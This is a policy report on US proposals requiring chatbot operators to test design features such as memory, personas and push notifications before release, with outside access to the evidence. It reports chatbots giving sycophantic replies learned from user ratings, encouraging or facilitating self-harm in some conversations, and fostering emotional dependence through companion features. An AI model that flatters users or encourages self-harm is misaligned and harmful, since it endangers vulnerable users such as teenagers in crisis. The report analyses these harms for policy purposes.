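# Independent Access to Safety Evidence on Chatbot Design Features Before Release

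## What the proposal asks of chatbot companies

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The company that offers a chatbot to users, called its operator, makes many design choices in advance, such as whether the chatbot remembers what a user told it last month, whether it plays a character, how warmly it speaks, and whether it sends phone notifications to users who have stopped writing. Several US legislators, state attorneys general and advocacy groups want operators to show that the riskier of these choices are safe before users get them. California made part of this idea law in September 2026.

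The full requirement has three parts:

1. The operator produces evidence about the safety of a feature.
2. People outside the company can examine that evidence.
3. Both happen before roll-out, the point at which the operator makes the feature available to users. A trial on a small test group counts as roll-out too.

### The example of a memory feature

If a chatbot carries topics and personal details from one conversation into the next, a safeguard that works well in a single conversation may weaken once the chatbot draws on weeks of earlier talk about the same distressing subject. California's legislators wrote this concern into their new statute as "the risk of degradation of the operator's child safety measures" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

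The first part of the proposal requires the operator to look for the problem. The operator might use scripts or an AI to simulate users, including a 14-year-old who returns every evening for a month to talk about self-harm, and compare the chatbot's replies with memory on and off. If no one has to run such a test, the operator can truthfully report that it knows of no problem, and outsiders can examine only the finished product.

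Suppose the operator runs the test and reports no rise in harmful replies. An outside examiner with access to the files might find that the simulated teenager returned only three times instead of thirty, or that the engineers tested an older model than the one they plan to release. Without that access, everyone else has to rely on a summary from the operator, whose launch date depends on the result.

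Timing matters because a memory feature changes the situation of the people who use it. Two months after launch, the chatbot has built up profiles of real users, some of them have come to rely on its remembering them, and any harm to the first group has already happened. Evidence from a sound test at that point can still support a correction or a lawsuit, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

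### Features, content and who holds the records

A design feature is a choice about how a chatbot behaves or appears to users, as distinct from any single thing it says. For example, the message "I missed you today" is content, but the persona that leads the chatbot to write such messages every night is a feature, as is the push notification that delivers them at eleven o'clock. A rule about features, unlike a content rule that forbids certain statements, applies to a decision a company makes once that shapes a very large number of conversations, most of them harmless when read individually.

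Research with users gives some support to the focus on features. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of work at the research institute Data & Society with chatbot users, therapists, clinicians and engineers. The participants mostly knew that they were not talking to a person, but still found comfort in the conversations. That counts against relying on notices that the user is talking to a machine, which many state laws require. Oduro would instead restrict behaviour that fosters dependence, such as discouraging a user from ending a conversation, and would protect adults as well as children. Interviews of this kind can show that few people have the confusion a notice is meant to correct, but not how much harm a given feature does or how many people it harms.

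The line between feature and content is not always clear, since a romantic persona is both a setting and a stream of romantic sentences. Drawing that line also does not settle the constitutional question. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued against a federal bill on children's online safety on the grounds that the First Amendment does not let the government "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech" (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

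Outsiders also can't easily observe a feature's effects. The effect of memory or a persona shows up over weeks, and in the difference between users who have the feature and users who don't. The operator holds the conversation logs, and only the operator can run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares the results. A parent may have one child's transcripts. A researcher with an ordinary account can send messages and read the replies, but learns nothing about other people's experience.

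Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, has such an archive. Its users carry on conversations for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The archive includes private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered the data for sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then asked the court to protect it, as Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Users therefore have strong reasons to keep private the same records that could best show whether a feature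 does harm, and any scheme for outside access has to account for both.

### The attorneys general's letter

The most prominent version of this demand is a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies on 9 December 2025. An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory and can sue companies under its consumer protection laws. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group. California is not among the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The recipients included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the makers of companion apps such as Replika, Nomi AI and Chai AI.

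The Attorneys General (2025) complained of "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. By delusional output they meant anything false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot's pretence of being human. They traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If developers give too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model can learn to please users to the point of validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. Because this behaviour results from a training decision, a test of the product before release could in principle catch it.

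Sixteen numbered requests followed. Those on testing and outside scrutiny asked the companies to:

- run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before offering a model to the public;
- submit models to independent third-party audits that state and federal regulators can review;
- carry out regular, formal assessments of the effects on child safety, and share them with the auditors and regulators;
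- let independent parties such as academics and civil-society groups evaluate systems before release "without retaliation", and publish what they find without the company's approval;
- commit publicly to releasing safety test results before roll-outs.

The requests include all three parts of the requirement. The one on academics and civil society is especially broad because it combines early access, protection for the tester and freedom to publish. The requests are less precise about what must be tested. The first refers to models, so an operator that adds memory to a model already on the market could argue that it is not offering a new model. The request about publishing results before roll-outs fits that case better.

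The case for urgency rested on press reports, court filings and an advocacy group's study of Character.AI accounts registered to children. The incidents included the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and hospitalisations for psychosis. These cases are good reason to ask companies to investigate, but they don't show which feature contributed to which outcome, or how often. The companies hold much of the data that could show this.

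In their letter, the attorneys general relied on existing laws that require companies to warn of risks, keep defective products off the market and avoid unfair or deceptive practices. They also cited a Maryland statute that requires companies to assess the impact of online products on children. The letter created no new legal duty. The attorneys general asked the companies to email four named officials by 16 January 2026, committing to the changes and giving dates for a meeting.

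OpenAI initially said it was reviewing the letter, and Microsoft declined to comment, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. Any formal replies the companies sent by the deadline do not seem to be public, so it is unclear which of the 13, if any, agreed to outside evaluation before release.

Some companies have changed their products without a legal order, but they or a later owner could undo those changes. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in 2025. According to the Illinois Attorney General, 40 attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy case that the company's limits for minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them.

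On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while it sped up safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The suits rest on state consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if the states win, courts in this type of lawsuit examine a company's evidence years after users got the product.

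### Adam's Law and a stricter model

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, moves some of that examination earlier. Its name honours Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot before his suicide in 2025, at the age of 16. The law applies to operators of companion chatbots, which California defines as chatbots that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. The law excludes customer-service bots, certain video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants, and it exempts operators that identify and exclude under-18s from most of its duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators with chatbots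 already on the market have until 1 January 2029 for a first outside audit, and those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need none before 2032. The law only partly meets the three-part requirement. An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, but the outside audit often comes later, and independent researchers gain no right to examine anything.

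The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a stricter alternative. It is a model bill, which legislators can introduce as their own, and it has no legal force unless a legislature enacts it.

Trade groups opposed even the California version. According to a July 2026 California State Assembly committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended its "overly prescriptive and burdensome" obligations. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to overlap with SB 243, the state's earlier law on companion chatbots, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The bill's revenue threshold for audits partly addresses the concern about startups. An earlier version of the bill, available in CalMatters' bill record, also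 included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but legislators dropped it.

### Congress and the power to override state laws

Another industry-friendly argument is that companies would face too many different state laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose warns that a "patchwork" of laws would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The count covers bills introduced, so operators must follow fewer laws than it suggests. But operators that serve the whole country face different rules in different states, and only Congress can replace those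 with a single national rule.

As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted a general rule on chatbot safety evidence or a measure overriding the states' chatbot laws. The bill that has advanced furthest is the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the House passed 267 to 117 on 29 June. It would require parental controls for AI chatbots and other services. A compromise before the vote changed the clause that displaces state law so that states may keep stricter rules. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling", Roll Call reported. On that reading, the bill would not override Adam's Law.

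The Senate has gone its own way. Several senators consider the House package too weak, and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design features and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Individual senators have put forward chatbot bills as well:

- John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework on child safety, privacy and parental control, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
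- Senators Kim and Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

Broader AI legislation is the larger threat to state chatbot laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It is debatable whether that would cover Adam's Law, because the California duties apply to offering a chatbot to users, not to building the underlying model. The same month, the White House offered to accept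 federal online safety and age-verification laws if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft that surfaced in September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

California's dates still apply to operators unless Congress acts. If a three-year suspension became law in 2027 and covered Adam's Law, it would still be in force on 1 January 2029, when the first outside audits are due.

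## Whether companies should have to prove safety, and to what standard

A US software company can normally release a product without showing anyone that it is safe. If the product injures someone, that person has to go to court and prove that the product or its maker was to blame. Adam's Law changes this order a little for chatbots that admit children, and stricter proposals would reverse it. The case for reversing it goes as follows:

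1. Operators hold most of the evidence about what their features do to people.
2. Operators have commercial reasons not to look for bad news, and not to share it if they find it.
3. Lawsuits and investigations begin only after someone has come to harm.
4. So the operator should produce the evidence, and should do it before release.

### Why the company, and why before release

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had to use its legal powers to find out whether companies had tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to report "what steps, if any" they had taken to evaluate the chatbots' safety, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

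Outsiders can still learn a good deal without the company's help. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that OpenAI could likely have caught this failure before release if the law had required a risk assessment. That seems right, since outsiders found it. But their testing came after teenagers had the product, and although it caught a fault that anyone can see in the replies, it could not have shown whether six months of nightly use makes a teenager lonelier.

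The claim about incentives rests partly on leaked documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that these showed Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, sees the problem as structural, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to competitors that don't. Litigation may add to the problem. Internal research on social media has come out through whistleblowers and lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a chatbot company not to run a study whose results could later appear in court.

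Companies have reasons to look for problems, such as their reputation and the threat of being sued. For instance, OpenAI voluntarily tries to predict which users are under 18 and restricts what they can do. Carmakers also find many defects themselves and start most recalls voluntarily. Bernstein argues that carmakers do this because a regulator could otherwise order the recall, and that no agency has such power over companion chatbots.

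If the point about incentives is correct, though, it also counts against letting companies write their own assessments, because a company that would rather not find a problem can choose an easy test. It therefore supports an outside check more strongly than it supports requiring companies to produce their own assessments.

Social media is the obvious precedent for how long laws and verdicts can take to arrive. JCOTS reports that states began passing laws specifically on social media only within the last three years. The large verdicts are also recent, including the $375 million that New Mexico's attorney general won against Meta for misleading the public about safety. More than 1,400 school districts have sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Even plaintiffs who win may find little left to collect. Character.AI, which faces claims over teenage suicides, is bankrupt, and Disney opened the bidding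 for a licence to its technology at $20 million.

Defenders of liability reply that lawsuits also help prevent injuries, because a company that expects to pay for them will try to avoid causing them. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely the company is to pay. The families of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old in Florida, allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, says in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that existing law may already cover such harms. The group also notes that courts have not settled whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, protects chatbot output. The families must also show that the chatbot caused the injury, which is hard when the company holds most of the relevant data.

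Even if all three premises are true, they only justify requiring the operator to run the tests that can be done before release. Those tests may not settle every question about a feature, because some effects take years to appear.

### Costs, lost benefits and thin evidence

**Small firms.** The trade groups' complaint about startups has some force, because the fixed costs of testing weigh more heavily on small firms. No published estimates seem to exist of what an assessment or certification would cost a chatbot company, so the size of the burden is unknown. Legislators can reduce it in some ways. Adam's Law lets one assessment cover a set of comparable chatbots, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would scale fees to the size of the operator.

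Exempting small firms altogether is riskier because it could leave out some of the worst performers. JCOTS cites a study that simulated teenagers in a mental health emergency, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2%. The general-purpose products come mostly from large companies, while many companion apps come from small ones. One of the Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would have covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users.

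Public Knowledge raises a related worry about open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to adapt and can't control what others build. This is a good objection to holding developers liable, but a weaker one to a duty to test before release if that duty falls on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, as it does in Adam's Law.

Requiring companies to prove safety could deprive people of chatbots' benefits. Ambrose points out that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals, and that chatbots are available at any hour. A survey by RAND and Harvard researchers, cited by JCOTS, found that about 13% of young Americans, or 5.4 million people, have used generative AI for mental health advice. Some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, depression and anxiety, but these were small and short, and the evidence of benefit is about as weak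 as the evidence of harm. In one of these studies, on chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, the improvement was clear at two months and negligible at three.

How much users lose from a delay also depends on its length and on what they have in the meantime. If an operator spends three weeks testing a new memory feature, users keep the old chatbot for that time. They would lose far more from a drug-style review that took years. The worst case is a delay to a safety fix, such as an update that improves replies to suicidal users, and a sensible rule would let such fixes through quickly.

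Virginia's JCOTS found little evidence of general, population-level causal links between design features and emotional harm, but its report still recommends legislation. Most studies have small or unrepresentative samples and run for days or weeks. The products also keep changing, so a result from 2022 may not hold for the same chatbot two years later. Researchers also struggle to separate a chatbot's effect from everything else in a person's life.

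The evidence of severe harm to individuals is more detailed. JCOTS cites an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. These figures show that the failure happens in real conversations, but they don't measure how often it happens to typical users, because the researchers studied only people who reported harm.

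JCOTS gives two reasons to act now. First, governments have regulated other unsafe products based on harm to individuals, without waiting for proof of harm across a population. Second, companies hold back the data that would settle the question, so waiting for better evidence may mean waiting indefinitely. The report quotes researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have exploited scientific uncertainty "to delay accountability".

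This reasoning works best for rules that produce information or cost little, and much of JCOTS's proposal fits that description. Operators would file a risk assessment with Virginia's behavioral health department and report adverse incidents, and the commission would review the results after a year. JCOTS also suggests replacing blanket exemptions, such as those for customer service bots, with exemptions that operators earn by demonstrating their safeguards. It does not propose requiring state approval of chatbots before release.

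If researchers can't yet show that a feature harms people over time, they can't show that it is safe over time either, because both findings require the same long-term comparisons. A rule that demanded full proof of safety would therefore keep many features off the market regardless of their real effects.

### Liability, a duty of care and parental controls

Several groups think other rules would do more good than proof before release.

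The most developed alternative is *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three consumer, privacy and children's groups that treats chatbots as products. A summary by EPIC, one of the three groups, also titled *People-First Chatbot Bill*, compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. More than 70 organisations back the model bill, and legislators introduced it in seven states in early 2026, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*.

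A federal version followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which has not become law. Under it:

- A user whom a chatbot injures could recover damages even if the company "exercised all reasonable care".
- Companies would assess the risk of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use every month, with metrics that the FTC sets, and publish information about the results every quarter.
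- Companies would have to switch off, for users they know or should know are minors, any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of those harms.
- A company that failed to do so would owe an injured person at least $50,000 on top of actual damages, rising to $100,000 for emotional dependence or compulsive use and $250,000 for the gravest harms.

The bill protects adults as well as children, and a company cannot escape liability by pointing to a weak industry standard. But the bill does not require an assessment before release, and an injured user suing under the general liability rule still has to prove causation. Large companies can also afford lawsuits more easily than small ones, as Public Knowledge notes.

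According to Public Knowledge, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate proposal, would put the burden of proof on a developer, but only after its AI system has caused harm. The developer would then have to prove either that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Ambrose considers such duties vague and expects "expensive, frivolous lawsuits". Companies that fear being sued might also stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality with the teenagers who most need help. This risk is real. The group's proposal does partly address the vagueness, because companies would demonstrate reasonable care through safety evaluations for minors and publish the results. The duty of care would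 therefore serve mostly as a legal reason to produce proof of safety, rather than as an alternative to it.

Ambrose, who also wants more research, prefers parental controls because families differ and a feature that harms one child may help another. Adam's Law relies on parents too, since only a parent can change some of its default settings. But controls leave adults unprotected and require parents to manage settings across many products. People JCOTS consulted said some parental features do not work well in practice. More fundamentally, a parent deciding whether to turn on memory needs evidence of what it does to children like theirs, which parental controls can't supply.

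### Four standards, from weak to strong

"Prove that it is safe" can mean very different things. The table ranks four versions by how much they require before release.

| Standard | Who decides | What counts as failure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment (Adam's Law) | The operator; later a court, if a prosecutor sues | A missing or incomplete assessment, or no reasonable step to reduce a risk it identifies | Civil penalties or a court order |
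| Reasonable basis (US advertising law) | The company; later the FTC or a court | A claim made without adequate evidence in hand | Usually an order to stop making the claim |
| Outside certification (Future of Life Institute) | An evaluator whom the state assigns | Design or safeguards that fall short of state standards | No release until the evaluator certifies the chatbot |
| Pre-market approval (US drug law; Bernstein) | A government agency | Failure to convince the agency | No sale until the company fixes the problem and reapplies |

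### What Adam's Law requires

The risk assessment is in section 21812(a) of the new statute, which CalMatters' bill record reproduces. Before an operator that admits children releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must:

- perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" of how the chatbot's design, configuration and operation affect child users;
- summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm";
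- describe its methods in general terms, and cite the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and research it consulted;
- describe any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks, or justify why it ran none;
- describe any child safety organisation, expert or researcher it consulted in developing new methods;
- take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any child safety risk that the assessment identifies.

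An assessment that the operator made to comply with another law will do if its scope and effect are substantially similar.

The statute defines four covered harms: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", a highly offensive intrusion on legal privacy rights, and unlawful discrimination. An operator might argue that the phrase "reasonable child" excuses it from assessing emotional harm that only an unusually fragile child would suffer, even though fragile children are the main worry. The physical harm category, which would include suicide, has no such qualification.

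Section 21812(a) does not set a minimum test score. Suppose an operator simulates 100 conversations with a teenager in crisis and the chatbot responds appropriately in 22. The operator adds a hotline message, repeats the test and gets 40 appropriate responses. It records both results and the change, then releases the chatbot. The operator does not have to file the assessment with anyone or wait for approval. Someone outside the company would decide what was reasonable only if a prosecutor later argued that the hotline message did not "reasonably mitigate" the risk.

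The wording also leaves some doubt, which courts will have to resolve, about how much testing an operator must do. A summary of "any evaluation" could be very short if the operator ran few evaluations. But the word "comprehensive" and the duty to justify relying only on public benchmarks suggest that more testing is required.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, though it is unclear how a court would count the children "affected" by a poor assessment. Families can't sue under the statute over the assessment. They can sue over other duties, such as crisis protocols and default settings, but only when a child has suffered actual harm.

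Elsewhere in the law, legislators set the rules for specific features instead of requiring operators to prove those features safe. The law requires memory and push notifications to be off by default for children, and it requires reasonable measures against romantic behaviour and excessive flattery.

### Evidence for a claim

US advertising law sets a stricter test in one respect, because advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. The FTC has required this since a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer. Under its 1984 policy statement, how much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. For health and safety claims, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific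 evidence.

A company can break this rule even if its claim is true, because the violation is making the claim without support. Unlike the assessment in Adam's Law, the rule also requires the evidence to support a conclusion. An operator that honestly records a terrible test result can still comply with section 21812(a), but it can't use that result to support the claim "safe for teens".

According to Public Knowledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". If the FTC treated this as a claim about the product, OpenAI would have needed adequate tests to support it before Altman made it. The public has no good way to check whether OpenAI had such tests.

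The weakness of this duty is that it applies only when a company makes a claim. An operator that adds a romantic persona and says nothing about its safety owes no evidence. The FTC also counts implied claims, and a name like "ChatGPT for Teens" arguably implies that the product suits teenagers. A legislature could go further and treat releasing a chatbot to minors as a claim that it is safe for them. Without such a change, the usual penalty only requires the company to stop making the claim, and it can keep offering the feature.

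### Certification before release

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, the model bill mentioned earlier, a chatbot open to the general public or likely to attract minors "must pass a State-overseen safety evaluation" before anyone may deploy it. The evaluation covers at least five categories of foreseeable harm to minors:

1. Mental health harms, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, substance use, emotional dependency and grooming.
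2. Physical harm to the child or others, with child sexual abuse material in the same category.
3. Harmful data practices, such as how the company collects, keeps and trains on minors' data.
4. Engagement mechanics and interfaces that are unsuitable for the child's age.
5. Financial exploitation, including manipulative sales practices.

Under this bill, by contrast, a state-assigned evaluator would compare the chatbot's 40 good replies out of 100 with a state standard. If the standard were 90, the operator could not release the chatbot. The bill does not specify how safe a chatbot must be. It leaves a state agency to write the standards, with advice from child development experts, AI safety researchers and mental health professionals, and to review them at least once a year.

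The bill gives the agency 180 days after it takes effect to publish standards, but operators of existing chatbots must submit to an evaluation within three months. Evaluators could therefore have no standards to certify against for up to three months, and new chatbots could not launch until the agency published the standards. The bill also sets no deadline for an evaluator's decision and no procedure for appeal.

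A certificate also does not protect the operator from lawsuits. The bill adds a duty of care and makes operators and developers liable for actual injuries even if they took all reasonable care. This liability makes sense if evaluators sometimes miss things, and it gives operators a reason to do more than the minimum. It also means a small company would face both costs that critics complain about, testing before release and lawsuits afterwards.

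In 2025, California legislators passed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not hold harmful conversations. Governor Newsom vetoed it as too restrictive. Because chatbots produce their replies probabilistically, no company could honestly guarantee a perfect record, so a standard of zero failures comes close to a ban.

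Utah's HB 452 takes a more practical approach to mental health chatbots, using testing to ensure that a chatbot "poses no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. Ambrose, who opposes a broad duty of care, praises this rule. The rule works because a mental health chatbot has a stated purpose and can be compared with a human service. A persona that plays a user's girlfriend has no equally obvious comparison.

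### Approval and recall, as for drugs

Lawmakers have already proposed licensing chatbots, as in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Chatbot Licensing Act*, a 2025 bill. Bernstein makes the fullest argument for licensing. Under Bernstein's scheme, a company would have to demonstrate before launch that its companion chatbot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would report problems, and a government body could order a recall.

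The comparison with drugs is convincing on several points. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, so asking the maker for evidence is not unusual. A single standard protects a careful company from being undercut by a careless one. A refusal also need not be final. More than a third of applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most applicants who resubmit eventually succeed. One of Bernstein's own examples is less encouraging, since by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved only 11 of the 21 new drugs that received such letters in 2023.

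But a drug has a fixed formula, a dose, a condition it treats and an outcome that doctors can measure. People use the same chatbot for homework, grief and flirting, so it is unclear what a trial should measure. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, which is why they approve cancer drugs with severe side effects. All three of Bernstein's conditions concern harm, so a companion chatbot that greatly helped isolated adults would get no credit for it.

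The condition about human relationships is the hardest to meet. Bernstein accepts that the full effects on social development may not be visible for years. If so, no company could show before launch that its chatbot avoids them, however safe the product was. An agency would have to accept short-term evidence instead or refuse to approve any chatbot.

Chatbots change after approval as the technology develops and business incentives shift, so Bernstein proposes monitoring them for as long as they are in use. To the objection that this would be burdensome, Bernstein replies that companies already collect usage data for their own purposes. They do, but data on how long people talk to a chatbot does not directly show whether they have stopped seeing their friends.

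US law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would extend regulation to software that affects health, whatever its maker intends. That could also cover social media and video games, and the limits of such a rule are unclear. Bernstein does not settle whether the FDA, the FTC or a new body should have this power, or address the debate over how well FDA approval works for drugs. States would struggle to fill this gap in federal law. JCOTS says Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

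Recall suits chatbots better than approval does, because an operator can disable a feature for every user with one update, much as carmakers now fix some defects remotely, and nobody has to return anything. Bernstein would enforce the rules on foreign companies through Apple's and Google's app stores. But some users become very distressed when an update changes their companion's personality, which Bernstein takes as a reason to act before more people become attached.

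The case for demanding complete proof before launch is also weaker when a feature is easy to recall. If a regulator can quickly withdraw a feature that turns out to increase loneliness, it can allow the release on incomplete evidence and monitor the effects closely. That approach doesn't suit risks of suicide or sexual exploitation, because withdrawing the feature later does nothing for the first victims. Those are also the harms that simulated conversations can test for in advance. A regulator could reasonably require a pass mark on tests for acute dangers before release, and rely on monitoring and recall for slower harms.

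Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors already work as recalls because a company can bring back a product once it has made it safe, but this is only partly true. A recall follows a finding about a particular product and ends when the maker fixes the defect. The GUARD Act, one of Bernstein's examples, would prohibit minors from using AI companions as a class. A company could return to the market by removing the companion features, but nobody would be responsible for reviewing evidence, however strong, that its companion was safe.

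## Which features and which changes trigger the check

Operators update their chatbots often, and many updates, such as a new font, don't affect safety. A rule that requires evidence before release therefore has to specify which features or products it covers and how big a change requires the operator to test again.

### Three ways to define a high-risk feature

A high-risk design feature is one that a law or proposal singles out for extra proof of safety because it may cause serious harm. Legislators can list these features, describe the effects that make a feature dangerous, or cover every feature in a certain type of product.

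Under Adam's Law, an operator must switch off memory and push notifications for children by default, and must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of its companion chatbots, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' bill record. The law also lists fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent, including romance, excessive flattery, claiming to be sentient or human, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

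With a list of features, an engineer can quickly get a clear answer about some of them, such as whether notifications are off. But legislators can list only the features they have thought of. California's list doesn't mention a human-sounding voice or an animated face. It also omits rewards at unpredictable intervals, which Colorado's HB 1263 addresses, as Ambrose notes. Operators can also exploit the definitions. California's definition of memory excludes information that the chatbot uses to "enable user preferences", so an operator might try to store "likes to talk about her breakup at night" as a preference.

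An operator can't avoid the risk assessment by leaving memory and notifications out of a new companion chatbot, because the list does not determine when an assessment is required.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* defines risky features by their effects. In the June 2026 version, Winters and colleagues would make companies switch off, for minors, any feature or setting that creates an unreasonable risk of one of three outcomes:

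- **Covered harm:** death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment.
- **Emotional dependence:** behaviour or statements indicating that the user relies on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection.
- **Compulsive usage:** persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major activity such as sleeping, eating, learning or socialising.

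The January version, by Winters and colleagues, had no such test. It required monthly assessments of "risks of harm to users" and left it to a state official to describe those risks. The federal version has the same test as the June text.

A test based on a feature's effects can apply to a voice, a reward scheme or a feature that nobody has invented yet. But applying it requires knowing those effects, and a new feature's effects may be unknown before release. Effects also depend on how features are combined. Memory may be harmless in a recipe assistant but risky in a persona that plays a teenager's boyfriend. One sign of emotional dependence in the definitions is distress at the prospect of losing access, which would fit many teenagers whose parents threaten to delete an app. The covered harms also leave out sexual exploitation and any eating disorder that hasn't become an emergency.

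Under the June text, the attorney general or another official would also write rules prohibiting features that create an unreasonable risk for minors. The effect test would therefore probably lead to a list of prohibited features, but an official could update it without new legislation.

The assessment duty in Adam's Law depends on the type of product. If a chatbot meets California's definition of a companion chatbot, the operator must assess it as a whole. The assessment therefore covers combinations of features, as well as features that no legislator has named. The duty doesn't cover the same features in products that the definition excludes, so a smart speaker that chats with a child every night could fall outside the law.

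The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids most of these gaps because it covers nearly every public chatbot. The drawback is that a chatbot that handles a shop's returns would also need a certificate from a state-assigned evaluator.

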